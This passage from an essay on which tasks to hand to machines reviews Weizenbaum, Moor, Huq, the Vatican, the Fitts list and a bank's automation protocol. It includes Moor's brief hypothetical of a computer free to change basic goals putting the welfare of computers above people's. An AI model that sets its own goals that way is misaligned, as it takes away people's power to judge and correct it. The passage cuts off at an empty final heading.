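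The cliff-edge principle conflicts with both maxims as people usually apply them. Young and Stanton observe that "automate everything we can" is rarely the same as "automate everything". When a machine can't yet do a whole task, an engineer who follows the first maxim builds the partial automation that the principle forbids. Once a machine can do the whole task, the principle allows a complete handover even if people were doing the task well and needed no help, whereas Endsley's rule does not. Young and Stanton cite her advice with approval, but even before full automation is possible, a designer who follows it could break the principle by choosing a middle level of automation if nothing lower met the need.

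Much depends on what counts as a whole task. Young and Stanton accept stability control in cars, which does only part of the driving, because it handles something that drivers do with little conscious thought or could not do fast enough. They object when a machine takes over part of a task that people control consciously and then relies on them to take it back. They accept dishwashers because the owner can close the door and forget about the machine until the cycle ends.

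Dishwashers aren't perfectly reliable, though. They are acceptable because a failure means dirty plates, and nobody has to step in within seconds to prevent something worse. Perfect reliability is therefore too strict a condition, and a better one would be that nobody has to intervene quickly when the machine fails. This would also explain why methods that worked in factories cause trouble on the road, where a motorway driver may have only a few seconds to take over. Merat and Louw, in a chapter on automated vehicles, note that engineers traditionally divided tasks between people and machines in settings such as factory floors, where users could start and stop a task and a slow handover did no harm.

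### The cost of waiting

The main objection is that holding automation back means giving up its benefits in the meantime. Young and Stanton cite Kalra and Groves's estimate of the lives lost by waiting for nearly perfect automated cars, and grant that it has some statistical merit. But they question whether such estimates account for drivers getting worse at driving when the car does most of it. That doubt is fair for cars that need a driver on standby, but it doesn't apply to cars without drivers, because no driver's skill or attention can lapse.

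Their main answer, which extends their proposal for cruise control, is to use the same sensors and software to inform people instead of replacing them. Carmakers could also help drivers see the edges of badly marked rural roads. Sometimes a simpler device would do, such as brake lights that help drivers judge how fast they are closing in on the car ahead.

Giving drivers better information recovers some of the benefit lost by waiting to automate. But it does little for a driver who has fallen asleep, and it saves no labour, which was one of Chapanis's reasons for mechanising. It may not even make people safer. Stanton himself warned, in earlier work with a driving simulator, that drivers who can see better may change how they drive and cancel out the benefit.

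Limiting automation does not have to stop a machine from improving. The benefits office could have its program highlight missing documents while caseworkers make every decision. The office could also record what the program would have decided and compare that with the caseworkers' decisions, to learn where the program fails before any claimant depends on it. This is harder with cars, because recording what the software would have done while a person drives does not show how other road users would have reacted.

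The losses from waiting also depend on how long the wait lasts. In 2023 Young and Stanton expected it to be "several decades" before technology could take over a task as complex as driving with no person to fall back on. In the ordinary sense of "driverless", their forecast was already out of date, because Waymo had opened a taxi service with nobody at the wheel to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By 2026 it was carrying paying passengers in several American cities. But Waymo's cars don't yet meet Young and Stanton's stricter definition, because they work only within set areas and staff advise them remotely when they meet a situation that the software can't resolve. No company yet offers a car that can drive itself anywhere, in all conditions, without human support.

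The taxis suggest a milder version of the cliff-edge principle, in which a company automates the whole task in one area at a time. Passengers never have to take the wheel, which removes the danger that worried Young and Stanton most. But some leftover tasks have moved to remote staff, who have to handle whatever the software could not, at short notice. They are in a similar position to Bainbridge's plant operators, except that a taxi can often stop and wait for an answer.

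## The case that some tasks should never be given to machines

Young and Stanton would let a machine do all the driving once it could do so reliably. Their objection is a performance objection, which disappears if the machine does the task well enough. Bainbridge's worry that operators lose their skills is mostly of the same kind, since their lack of practice does no harm in a plant that never needs them. A principle objection remains however well the machine does the task. An example is the view that no computer should ever sentence a prisoner, even one that sentences more fairly than any judge.

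### Weizenbaum on judgment and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum made the classic case against giving some tasks to machines in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He had worked on automation himself. In the 1950s he joined General Electric to work on a system that processed the Bank of America's cheques, and in the 1960s, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he wrote ELIZA, the forerunner of today's chatbots. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by picking keywords out of what people typed and turning them into questions. Berry (2023) recounts in *The Limits of Computation* that Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with a program that understood nothing.

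He accepted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that they might sometimes reach "correct" ones. But he wrote that they would do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2024, *Judging Computation*). Evidence that a program agreed with the best judges in 99 cases out of 100 would not have changed his mind.

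This argument rests on Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing. According to Just Tech's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he saw deciding as a computation that someone could eventually program, and choosing as the product of judgment, which can include non-mathematical factors such as emotions. He thought computers would always lack compassion and wisdom.

At a benefits office, checking whether a claimant's savings exceed the legal limit is what Weizenbaum calls deciding. Suppose instead that a claimant missed the deadline by a week because her mother was dying, and that the rules let the office accept late claims for "good cause". A caseworker who accepts the claim can imagine what that week was like. A program might accept it because officials accepted 94% of earlier late claims that mentioned a death. She gets the same answer from both, but the program's answer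 is based on other people's files. Weizenbaum would say that this is not an acceptable basis for how the office treats her.

The distinction is harder to draw now than it was in 1976. A chatbot can at least include the grief described in a claimant's letter among the facts it considers. Weizenbaum also wrote that a computer's logic could have only one outcome, which isn't true of programs that choose their words partly at random. But he compared computers' rulings to sophisticated coin-flipping, and choosing at random doesn't involve judgment either. He also claimed that only someone who has feelings, or who has lived a human life, can have an acceptable basis for judging people. That claim still stands, though he asserted it more than he argued for it.

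He also left it unclear whether a better machine could change his mind. The words "always and necessarily" suggest that it couldn't. But he concluded that people "ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", because nobody yet had a way of making computers wise. The word "now" makes this an objection to computers' performance, which a wise computer would overcome. On either reading, the objection covers every task that demands wisdom. He named courts and psychiatry, but two assessors could easily disagree about whether refusing a late claim also demands wisdom.

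### Moor's reply

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor began by answering people who doubt that computers decide anything. He gave the counterexample of Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it could reach and picked a move. It learned which features of a position mattered by playing many games, some against itself, and in time it beat a human champion. Moor thought its choices could be called decisions. He argued that deciding doesn't require awareness, since drivers in heavy traffic make complicated decisions while thinking about something else. He also separated the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people may be able to make a president's decisions, but voters give only one person the power.

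Moor thought that a computer's competence at a task should be determined by testing. In 1958 the AI researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that computers would handle the whole range of human problems within the "visible future". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought further significant progress extremely unlikely. Moor held that neither side had the evidence, and that nobody knew how competent computers could be at most kinds of decision. AI has since made the significant progress that Dreyfus thought unlikely, which supports Moor's advice not to rule out a machine's competence in advance.

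The right way to test a machine depends on the standards for the task. Under clear standards, anyone can tell afterwards whether a decision was correct, so a gambler who keeps picking winning horses is competent even if he can't explain how. Under fuzzy standards, such as those for grading, it is hard to sort decisions into correct and incorrect, but a colleague can ask a professor for the reasons behind individual grades. Moor thought computers could pass this kind of test too. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on antibiotics, used more than 200 rules and could show a doctor how they had led to its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommended treatments acceptable.

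Weizenbaum argued that computers are outsiders to human affairs, as people can be outsiders to a foreign culture, and so must decide on an inappropriate basis. Moor replied that this confuses missing information with incompetence. A doctor from elsewhere may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone who lives there, and a computer may be very good at treating infections even though it never has one. He also complained that Weizenbaum never made clear whether a "basis" was the computer's internal workings or the justification it offers. A computer could conceivably back its rulings with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice. Moor allowed that this might never happen, but Weizenbaum had not shown that it was impossible.

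The reply succeeds against the claim that a computer could never be competent to judge, but it is less effective against the possibility that a competent decision was made for bad reasons. MYCIN's explanations listed the rules it had actually used, whereas a language model can write a persuasive justification for refusing a claim without revealing what produced the refusal. Berry notes that the reasoning of such systems is often opaque. Human officials also invent reasons afterwards, so this is an objection to badly explained decisions, whoever makes them. Someone who would reject even a sound and honestly explained ruling from a machine needs a different argument, about who is entitled to judge.

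Moor was equally critical of people who trust computers too easily. He imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when it had only listed the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. Weizenbaum had warned in 1972 that humans would no longer be responsible for "what the machine says". Moor agreed with him on this point, since he thought people must keep asking how anyone had shown that a computer was competent and why it was better to use one.

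### Three dubious maxims

A computer may be the wrong choice for a task even if it does the task competently. Moor considered three rules for when this is the case and called them "dubious maxims" because each is plausible but has exceptions.

One proposal is that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. A computer could competently choose which shoe someone puts on first in the morning, but this would be a pointless intrusion. But people might also want to keep certain medical decisions, and Moor saw a powerful moral argument for letting a computer make these if it made them far better.

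Another view is that computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently. Moor made exceptions for jobs such as some factory work and long space journeys, which may be so boring, slow or dangerous that sparing people from them is worth some loss of competence. The robot that inspects tanks and misses a few more cracks than a person would is one example.

The maxim that seemed most reasonable to him is that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. As a counterexample, he imagined a world in which computers drove the cars and deaths fell substantially, but accidents soared whenever people overrode the computers. In that world, it would be better to make overriding impossible.

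These examples show that each maxim has exceptions, though any of them could still be a sensible presumption. In every example Moor weighs benefits against harms, which will not persuade someone who thinks a patient has a right to decide about her own body even if she decides badly. A patient would probably welcome a better answer about which drug is most likely to cure her, but Moor's medical case does not separate that question from whether she should have the treatment at all.

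Moor's driving example also doesn't distinguish a passenger's power to grab the wheel from a government's power to order the cars off the road. A government could keep its override even if passengers lost theirs. The example is a reason to remove the passenger's override but not the government's, which people would need if the cars turned out worse than expected.

Moor himself thought people should treat computer decisions as instruments and use them wherever they best serve human goals. His one exception was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. These goals include promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering and searching for truth. People judge a computer's decisions by how well they serve these goals, and would have no standard left if the computer could change the goals. A computer could then put the welfare of computers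 above that of people, and its decisions would count as good by the new standard.

This is an objection in principle, and making machines more capable wouldn't overcome it, because nobody can say what "more capable" means here until someone has set the goals. Moor thought we would lose little by his exclusion, since basic goals stay fairly constant and people rarely decide to change them.

### Can goals be kept apart from ordinary decisions?

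People have to set priorities among goals much more often than they have to change the goals themselves. Everyone at the benefits office may agree that it should pay people who are entitled to benefits and should not waste public money. Staff still have to weigh these aims against each other in every doubtful claim.

Suppose a program estimates the probability *p* that a claim is valid. If paying someone who isn't entitled does harm *A*, and refusing someone who is entitled does harm *R*, then paying does less harm on average when (1 − *p*) × *A* is smaller than *p* × *R*, or when *p* is greater than *A* ÷ (*A* + *R*). An office that considers a wrong refusal four times as bad as a wrong payment should therefore pay any claim with more than a 20% chance of being valid. If it considers the two errors equally bad, the threshold is 50%. The office would therefore pay a claim with a 40% chance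 of being valid under the first ratio but refuse it under the second, even though the program and the evidence are the same.

By Moor's rule, people should set that ratio, because it determines the priority between two goals. In practice, people might not set it at all. A program trained to imitate past decisions picks up whatever ratio the caseworkers happened to use. An engineer who leaves the threshold at 50% has treated the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without noticing.

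Fairness between groups raises the same difficulty. Suppose the program flags claims it classes as invalid. Of 100 claims from the city, 50 are invalid, and of 100 from the countryside, 20 are. In both places the program catches 80% of the invalid claims and wrongly flags 10% of the valid ones. It therefore flags 45 claims in the city, of which 5 are valid, and 24 in the countryside, of which 8 are valid, so a flagged claim from the countryside is three times as likely to be a mistake. Equalising the share of flagged claims that are mistakes would make at least one of the other two rates unequal, and the office cannot determine by measurement which inequality matters more. The legal scholar Aziz Huq discusses this conflict in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), using programs that advise on bail, and calls it a problem of equity, not accuracy.

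People can settle some of these priorities beforehand and leave a program to apply them, but this gets harder as the harms become more varied. A refusal is worse for a tenant about to lose her home than for someone who can move in with his parents, and worse still if the tenant has a baby. Eventually a claim will involve a combination that no list of ratios covers, and the caseworker or the program will have to weigh it.

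Moor's exclusion therefore forbids either very little or a great deal. If it applies only to the most general goals, it permits a program to decide for itself how much the loss of a home matters. If it applies whenever one harm is weighed against another, it rules out his own example of driverless cars, which weigh passengers' time against pedestrians' safety whenever they choose a speed.

His distinction between ability and power suggests a solution. Legislators already leave much of the weighing to caseworkers and judges, and can correct them by changing the law. They could allow a program similar discretion, provided they can find out what priorities it is applying and change them. On this reading, people would never give up the power to correct the machine's priorities, however much the machine improved.

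### The right to a human decision

Some lawyers want to give each person a right to have a human make important decisions about them. European data-protection law contains a version of this right. Huq asked whether anything justifies this right when a government grants someone a benefit or uses coercion. The main examples are welfare claims, bail and parts of sentencing.

Huq found the most powerful case for the right to a human decision in a story told by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she lost her chance of federal housing assistance. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. But Huq also described a case in which insisting on human decisions did harm. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a program that was highly effective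 at identifying defective water pipes. The people who chose the pipes instead had a far lower success rate.

It isn't obvious what the right would guarantee, because people design every such program and choose the data it learns from. Huq concluded that it can only mean a right to human judgment after the machine has classified a particular person. Accuracy doesn't justify such a right, because machines will often make fewer errors than people on tasks that both can do. Huq also rejected arguments from people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, from the state's duty to reach reasoned and individual decisions, and from wider effects on society. He instead proposed a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which would incorporate due process, privacy and equality. Under that right, Taylor would have had a claim to a better background check.

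Huq had the most trouble with participation. Many people want to be heard in court even if it won't change the result. Huq checked whether the law protects this interest in comparable situations, and was sceptical of it if the law doesn't and nobody seriously objects. He admitted in a footnote that such examples probably cannot refute someone who believes that a state is legitimate only if people personally take part in its decisions about them, but he didn't find that belief compelling.

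Some complaints about not being heard are about how well a program works. A program that reads only tick-boxes can't take in a claimant's explanation that her mother was dying, but one that reads letters can. A better program would satisfy her if she only wants the explanation to affect the result, but not if she wants a person to hear it.

Huq still thought governments should not use machines where there is nothing suitable to predict, such as when there is no good measure of job performance, or for "ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments". He presented these as technical limits, which can change, and he thought machines' weakness at working out causes might be gone within a decade. But it is hard to see the ban on morally charged judgments as purely technical, and the ratio between wrong refusals and wrong payments suggests that even routine welfare decisions involve such judgments.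 Huq is closer to Weizenbaum here than his rejection of a right to a human decision would suggest.

More recently, Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, also found that the right had failed on every rationale, from accuracy to dignity. He wants the law to foster human agency in other ways as well, not only by having a person in the process. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* takes up Huq's conclusion and adds that the public's preference for human decisions may fade. Even if it does, people who believe the state owes them a human decision could still be right.

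### Judges who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, make the kind of argument that Huq's footnote left open. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A juror can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of God go I", which makes the verdict an act of self-rule by citizens who live under the same law. A computer that convicted someone of theft could not itself be tried for theft.

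They offer this as a reason for keeping some judgments human even if machines become better by every measure of results. They object to a judge who could never be in the defendant's position. That objection might not apply to a machine that could be a defendant, since they also write that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors and judges when it has robot defendants.

Their main example is the criminal jury. The argument extends easily to sentencing, and perhaps to refusing benefits, since a caseworker could lose her job and have to claim benefits herself. It gives no reason for people rather than machines to read forms or look for tumours on scans, because neither task involves passing judgment on anyone.

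Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, accepts that democracy requires role-reversibility as long as judges are human. But he treats it as a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. Suppose its purpose is to discourage cruel sentences, because judges will hesitate to impose a sentence they could face themselves. A legislature could get a similar result by capping the sentences a program may impose. But a cap would not work if the purpose is for citizens to be judged only by their equals.

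Role reversal comes in degrees among people too. A rich judge could legally become a benefits claimant but has little reason to expect it. If that legal possibility is enough to qualify someone to judge, the judge may still feel no sympathy. Requiring a realistic possibility would disqualify many human judges along with the computers.

In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) base more of the argument on mercy. They hold that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. There is something to this, because mercy seems to need someone who could fairly insist on the full penalty and chooses not to. A program that shortens the sentence of every offender who cares for a sick parent is only applying a rule, and one that shortens one sentence in 20 at random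 is running a lottery.

But the discretion that allows mercy also allows favouritism. When two judges rule differently on similar cases, as they often did in the study of court rulings, the lenient judge may be showing one defendant mercy that the other doesn't get. The argument also applies to only part of judging, since a program could propose each sentence while a judge kept the power to reduce it.

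### The argument from dignity

*Antiqua et nova* (2025), the Vatican's note on artificial and human intelligence, gives one of the fullest versions of the argument from dignity. It starts from the belief that God created people in his image, which gives each of them a worth that doesn't depend on what they can do. It also holds that only people are moral agents, who act freely and accept the consequences. The note quotes Pope Francis, who drew much the same distinction as Weizenbaum but with the terms reversed. For Francis, a machine "chooses" between possibilities, while people can also "decide" in their hearts.

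The Vatican welcomes AI that assists with diagnosis or brings care to isolated people, but it holds that decisions about a patient's treatment "should never be delegated to AI". It asks only for caution when algorithms are used to judge people by their past behaviour, because a record should not deny someone the chance to change, and algorithms must not rule out mercy and forgiveness. A program that refused benefits based on claimants' histories would call for this caution but would not fall under the ban. The Vatican also rejects the goal of replacing more and more human work with technology, so it disagrees with the maxim that whatever can be automated should be.

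Pope Leo XIV has since devoted an encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter, to safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He signed the encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of workers.

Several of the Vatican's objections in *Antiqua et nova* concern performance. The Vatican writes that AI "cannot currently replicate" moral discernment, which does not rule out a later system that can. Engineers can reduce the prejudice in the data behind a score, and researchers can measure whether patients who deal only with machines become lonelier. Better machines would not answer the point about moral agency, because a machine that cannot accept responsibility for a treatment cannot accept it even when the treatment is excellent.

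That point supports having a person answer for the treatment, but not necessarily make every decision in it. Some insulin pumps adjust a diabetic's dose while everyone is asleep. The Vatican's ban, taken strictly, would forbid them. If a doctor can satisfy the ban by prescribing the pump, a hospital could also satisfy it by prescribing a much more powerful system and leaving most of the treatment to it.

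Those who appeal to dignity without the theology have to explain what they mean by it. Huq cites a 2011 survey that found the justices of the US Supreme Court using the word in five senses, among them equality, liberty and personal integrity. He thinks it is useful only once a fuller theory has specified what it means. Two assessors who both care about an old man's dignity could disagree about who should help him wash. One might say he should have a human carer, because dignity means receiving care from someone who recognises him as a person, while the other might say he may be better off with a robot, because dignity means that strangers don't see him naked.

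Having a person involved doesn't guarantee dignity. An official who refuses 60 claims an hour without reading them treats claimants as entries in a file, just as a crude program would. Someone who wants to exclude even the best program on grounds of dignity has to hold that people are owed the attention of another person, and that no machine can give it.

If that is what people are owed, they should normally be able to decline it. The old man could choose between the carer and the robot, and the benefits office could let any claimant ask for a caseworker. The Vatican's rule on medical treatment is stricter, because it would apply even to a patient who preferred to leave the decision to a machine.

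## The case for deciding task by task, and the tests proposed

The Vatican's rule covers only one kind of decision, so hospital managers still have to work out whether a machine should book appointments, read scans or warn nurses that a patient is getting worse. Neither maxim helps them much while "can" and "needed" stay vague. Many engineers and researchers therefore think people should assess each task separately, and they have proposed several ways to do so since 1951.

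A whole job is usually too large to assess as one unit. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 job advertisements for the British civil service and had eight AI models estimate how much of each task current AI could do. Differences between tasks within the same role accounted for 65.3% of the variation, while profession and grade together explained only 4%. A single decision about caseworkers would therefore cover tasks that may need different answers.

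The estimates are rough. Ledingham and colleagues cite a study in which three leading AI models scored tasks with the same instructions, and the average scores differed by a factor of 3.6. They also stress that employers can't work out what to automate, or how staff should spend the time it frees, just from knowing what AI could do. When they had an AI model redesign 10,000 roles, it mostly replaced the tasks AI could do with reviewing AI output.

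### The Fitts list

The oldest test compares people and machines one ability at a time. The psychologist Paul Fitts edited the 1951 report on air traffic control that contained it. It has 11 entries:

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
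| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculating |
| Reasoning inductively, from examples to general conclusions | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

A designer uses the list as a test by splitting the work into functions and giving each one to whichever side is better at it. *Automation Should Be Like Iron Man, Not Ultron*, a column in Communications of the ACM, does this for a system that monitors computers. The machine takes readings every five minutes, because people would get bored and sloppy. It also raises alarms and draws the graphs. People interpret the graphs and track down faults, which takes improvisation.

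Machines have since overtaken people on several entries. In 2011, de Winter and Dodou cited machine learning, a form of inductive reasoning, and programs that beat people at recognising faces and reading lips in some conditions. In *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, de Winter and Hancock (2015) asked 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents from 103 countries to reassess the entries. The respondents thought machines were now better at detection, perception and long-term memory, which the 1951 report had credited to people. These are opinions rather than measurements, but few engineers would dispute them. The remaining entries on the human side are improvisation and judgment, and language models now do enough of both that people argue about those too.

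As entries change sides, the list assigns more and more work to machines. If machines became better at everything, following the list would lead to the same result as the first maxim, even though nobody had argued that people should be left with nothing to do. Fitts reasoned similarly in 1962 that if psychologists understood exactly how a person performs a function, engineers should be able to build a machine that performs it as well or better. On this view, the left-hand column lists what psychologists had yet to explain. Fitts also called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

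Other critics object that the list leaves out safety, cost, job satisfaction and the way one task affects another. It also doesn't settle who should do a task that people and machines both do well, or that neither does well. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that refining such lists would not fix them, because they rely on the substitution principle that Hollnagel and Dekker criticised. They think designers should instead ask how to make people and machines "get along together". Clark, in *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym*, summarises an "Un-Fitts list" that Robert Hoffman and colleagues drew up in the same year. It describes what people must do for machines, such as keeping them aligned with their context and keeping them stable when the world changes.

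The columnist's example of getting along is a program his team built to repair the hundreds of computers it maintained, using the same tools and methods as the staff. If the program hit a problem it couldn't handle, it stopped and alerted the staff, and anyone working on a machine could block it from that machine. Emergency calls fell from one or two a day to less than one a week. Some of the leftover work even got easier, because the team had time to examine a risky recovery procedure and realised that nobody should be doing it. This is one engineer's account of his own project, and he admits he has no formula for repeating it.

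De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory of how engineers divide up work, not as a method for making the decision. They find that it does well on six standards for scientific models: plausible assumptions, consistency with existing knowledge, clarity, simplicity, fit with the data and success in predicting new cases. In aviation, for example, machines handle routine control while people diagnose problems and plan. De Winter and Dodou also note that the 1951 report warned that pilots could lose skills by relying on the autopilot, and that people might fail to take over from a broken machine. Bainbridge became known for both points three decades later.

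They complain in turn that designers can never use theories about cooperation to decide whether to automate a given function. De Winter and Eisma (2025), in *Ergonomics and human factors*, make this criticism more sharply, warning that researchers who think only in terms of whole systems can end up where "everything relates to everything and nothing is empirically testable".

The complaint is fair, because a team can't work out how to get along with a machine until someone has given the machine a task. But under this defence, the list no longer supports the claim that matters most to a manager, that engineers should automate whatever machines do better. Even if the list correctly predicts that engineers do this, the prediction isn't evidence that they are right to do it.

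### Judging the effect on people first

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, kept the question of who does what but changed the order in which designers consider the answer. A designer using their procedure takes these steps:

1. Identify which of the four stages the task involves and pick a provisional level of automation for each.
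2. Predict what this would do to the people who remain. Would they be overloaded, lose track of the situation, stop checking the machine or lose their skills? Change the levels if so.
3. Consider how reliable the machine is and what its wrong actions would cost, and change the levels again if necessary.
4. Repeat until no level needs changing.

The main criterion in this procedure is how automation affects people, so even a very accurate program can be given a low level of automation if it would leave its users unable to handle the cases it can't. Someone using the Fitts list starts with how well the machine performs and may never consider those effects.

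Another reason to treat the stages differently is that a hospital can check a diagnostic program against the truth, since a diagnosis is either right or wrong, even if nobody will know which for some time. Recommending surgery also requires weighing the harm of an unnecessary operation against that of an untreated disease, much as the benefits office has to weigh wrong payments against wrong refusals. If a doctor disagrees with the program's weighting of the two harms, the hospital can't call either recommendation an error without first deciding whose values count.

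This gives a reason, which the ten-level scale lacked, for allowing more automation at one stage than at another. Actions can still be automated. People accept a thermostat acting on its own, for example, because those in the room have already chosen the temperature and can change it.

The model proposed by Parasuraman and colleagues gets designers to consider the right things in a sensible order, but calling it "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate and how far, as they do, is too generous. It has no rule for how much lost skill is too much, or for how to weigh that loss against a lighter workload. Designers also have to predict the effects on people before the system exists, and some effects, such as the loss of experienced operators that worried Bainbridge, take years to appear. Two careful designers could therefore follow every step and choose different levels of automation.

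### The Santander protocol

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, try to remove that freedom by putting numbers on everything. They work at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, although their protocol is not the bank's official policy. They think standard cost calculations miss four risks: losing unwritten knowledge, losing the ability to cope when systems fail, getting into trouble with regulators, and losing the trust of customers and staff.

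An assessor fills in a 40-field form about a role, and fixed formulas turn the answers into a score from 0 to 1 for each risk, where 1 is the worst. The role then has to pass five gates in order, followed by a final check, and the first failure determines the outcome.

| Gate | To pass | If the role fails |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Automation saves at least 15% | Preserve: a person keeps the role |
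| Tacit knowledge | Score below 0.70 | Preserve |
| Resilience | Score below 0.70 | Preserve |
| Regulation | Score below 0.70 | Hybrid: AI does the work and a person supervises |
| Trust | Score below 0.70 | Augment: a person decides with help from AI |
| Final check | Weighted average of the four scores below 0.60 | Hybrid |

A role that passes every gate and the final check goes to the machine. The final check is for roles with several moderate risks. A role that scored 0.65 on all four would pass every gate, but its average would fail the check.

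The score for tacit knowledge, the kind people pick up from experience and can't fully write down, is

0.4 × (1 − *κ*) + 0.3 × *I* + 0.3 × *C*

Here *κ* is how far someone could put the role's judgment into explicit rules, *I* is how hard the knowledge would be to rebuild, and *C* is how much damage an error would do. *I* depends on the years of experience and months of training the role requires, and on whether only a few people have the knowledge. For a senior role that requires five years' experience, Rodríguez Arias and colleagues get *κ* = 0.41, *I* = 0.44 and *C* = 0.64. The score is therefore 0.4 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.64, or about 0.56, and the role passes.

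The protocol is applied to four example roles. Automation would halve the cost of each, so a manager who looked only at costs would automate them all.

- **Entering invoices** has low scores throughout and a weighted average of 0.10. The outcome is to automate.
- **Sorting out production incidents** scores 0.82 for resilience. Five automated systems depend on the role, there is no manual fallback, and the company can tolerate only an hour without it. The outcome is to preserve.
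- **Coaching managers** scores 0.83 for trust, because managers expect to talk to a person. The outcome is to augment.
- **Reviewing major technical designs** scores 0.80 for tacit knowledge. It takes ten years' experience, and 80% of cases are exceptions. The outcome is to preserve.

The protocol also addresses the objection that judging tasks one at a time can let a series of harmless decisions add up to a harmful one. Suppose a bank assesses five steps in granting a loan, finds each safe to automate, and automates them all. Nobody would then be left who could run the process by hand. The protocol issues a warning when machines do 80% or more of a process, measured by working time, unless the law requires a person at one of the steps. That exception is hard to justify, because a person who is required at one step may not know how to do the others.

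The protocol has several merits as a test. Its criteria are public and fixed in advance, each comes with a reason, and an assessor can see which score would have to change to reverse the outcome. Assessors can also use it to set a date for reviewing a verdict. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues assume that regulatory risk rises by 0.05 a year, so a role that passes the regulatory risk gate today with a score of 0.62 would fail it within three years.

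They acknowledge that they set the protocol's weights and thresholds by consensus inside their own lab, and that the example roles are invented. Nobody has yet compared the protocol's results with how real automation projects turned out, although a study is under way. They also acknowledge that an organisation could adjust the weights to get the answer it wanted, so they want a named person to sign off each change.

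No one has measured whether two assessors would fill in the form the same way. The protocol, like any formula, gives the same verdict for the same answers, but assessors could easily disagree about whether a role's need for expert judgment is 3 out of 5 or 5 out of 5. All four verdicts reportedly stay the same when the thresholds are raised by 14%, but that test kept the answers fixed, so it doesn't show whether assessors would agree.

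One of the formulas also seems to be backwards. It gives a lower resilience risk to a role in which people now catch new kinds of threat than to one in which they don't, although losing people who catch threats ought to be the greater loss. Changing the answer about new threats from "no" to "yes" lowers the score by about 0.17, which is more than the 0.12 by which the incident role failed its gate.

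The label "preserve" also covers both roles that fail the net-benefit gate and roles whose knowledge is irreplaceable. If automating a role would save only 10%, a person keeps it, even though nobody has found any value in having a person do it. The floor sweepers whom Hollnagel and Woods described would be preserved for this reason. A cheaper machine would end their protection but would not affect the people who review technical designs. Staff who learn only that their role is "preserved" can't tell which case applies to them.

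### What people are willing to hand over

All these tests leave out whether anyone wants the machine to do the task. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, put that question first. They proposed four factors that might explain how willing people are to delegate a task to AI:

- **Motivation:** whether the person enjoys the task, wants to master it or finds it valuable.
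- **Difficulty:** how much effort, expertise, creativity and social skill it takes, and how confident the person is of doing it well.
- **Risk:** how likely failure is, how much harm it would do, and whether someone would have to answer for it.
- **Trust:** whether the person believes that the AI is capable and will protect their interests, and needs it to explain itself.

Lubars and Tan then surveyed Americans on an online platform about 100 tasks, from brushing teeth to launching airstrikes. Each respondent rated one task on these factors and chose among four arrangements, numbered from 1 (no AI) to 4 (AI alone). Half considered doing the task themselves, and the other half having a qualified person do it. They kept 992 responses.

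The most popular choice was 2, in which a person leads and the AI helps. None of the 100 tasks averaged 3.5 or more, the level that would have meant a preference for full automation. Belief in the AI's ability was the best predictor of willingness to delegate, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.59 in the two halves of the survey (1 would be a perfect correlation). People were less willing to hand over tasks that needed social skills. Surprisingly, perceived risk had no reliable connection with their choices once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

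Motivation mattered less than trust overall, but it may explain some individual cases. Respondents thought scheduling an important business meeting was riskier than reading a bedtime story to their child, yet they were happy to let AI lead on the meeting (average 3.0) and wanted to keep the story largely for themselves (1.8). Comparing costs, errors or skills would not explain why a parent should go on reading aloud. Each average comes from only about five people, so the example illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it.

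The framework has an obvious weakness as a test, because people who rated the same task barely agreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, agreement was 0.06 for tasks respondents would do themselves and 0.17 for tasks they would give to an expert. Cleaning the house was among the most disputed. Some disagreement is reasonable, since one person can use a robot cleaner while a neighbour cleans by hand, but a benefits office can't run a different system for each opinion. Lubars and Tan meant to describe people's preferences, not to dictate policy, and they collected their data before chatbots became common.

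### Reading forms and refusing claims

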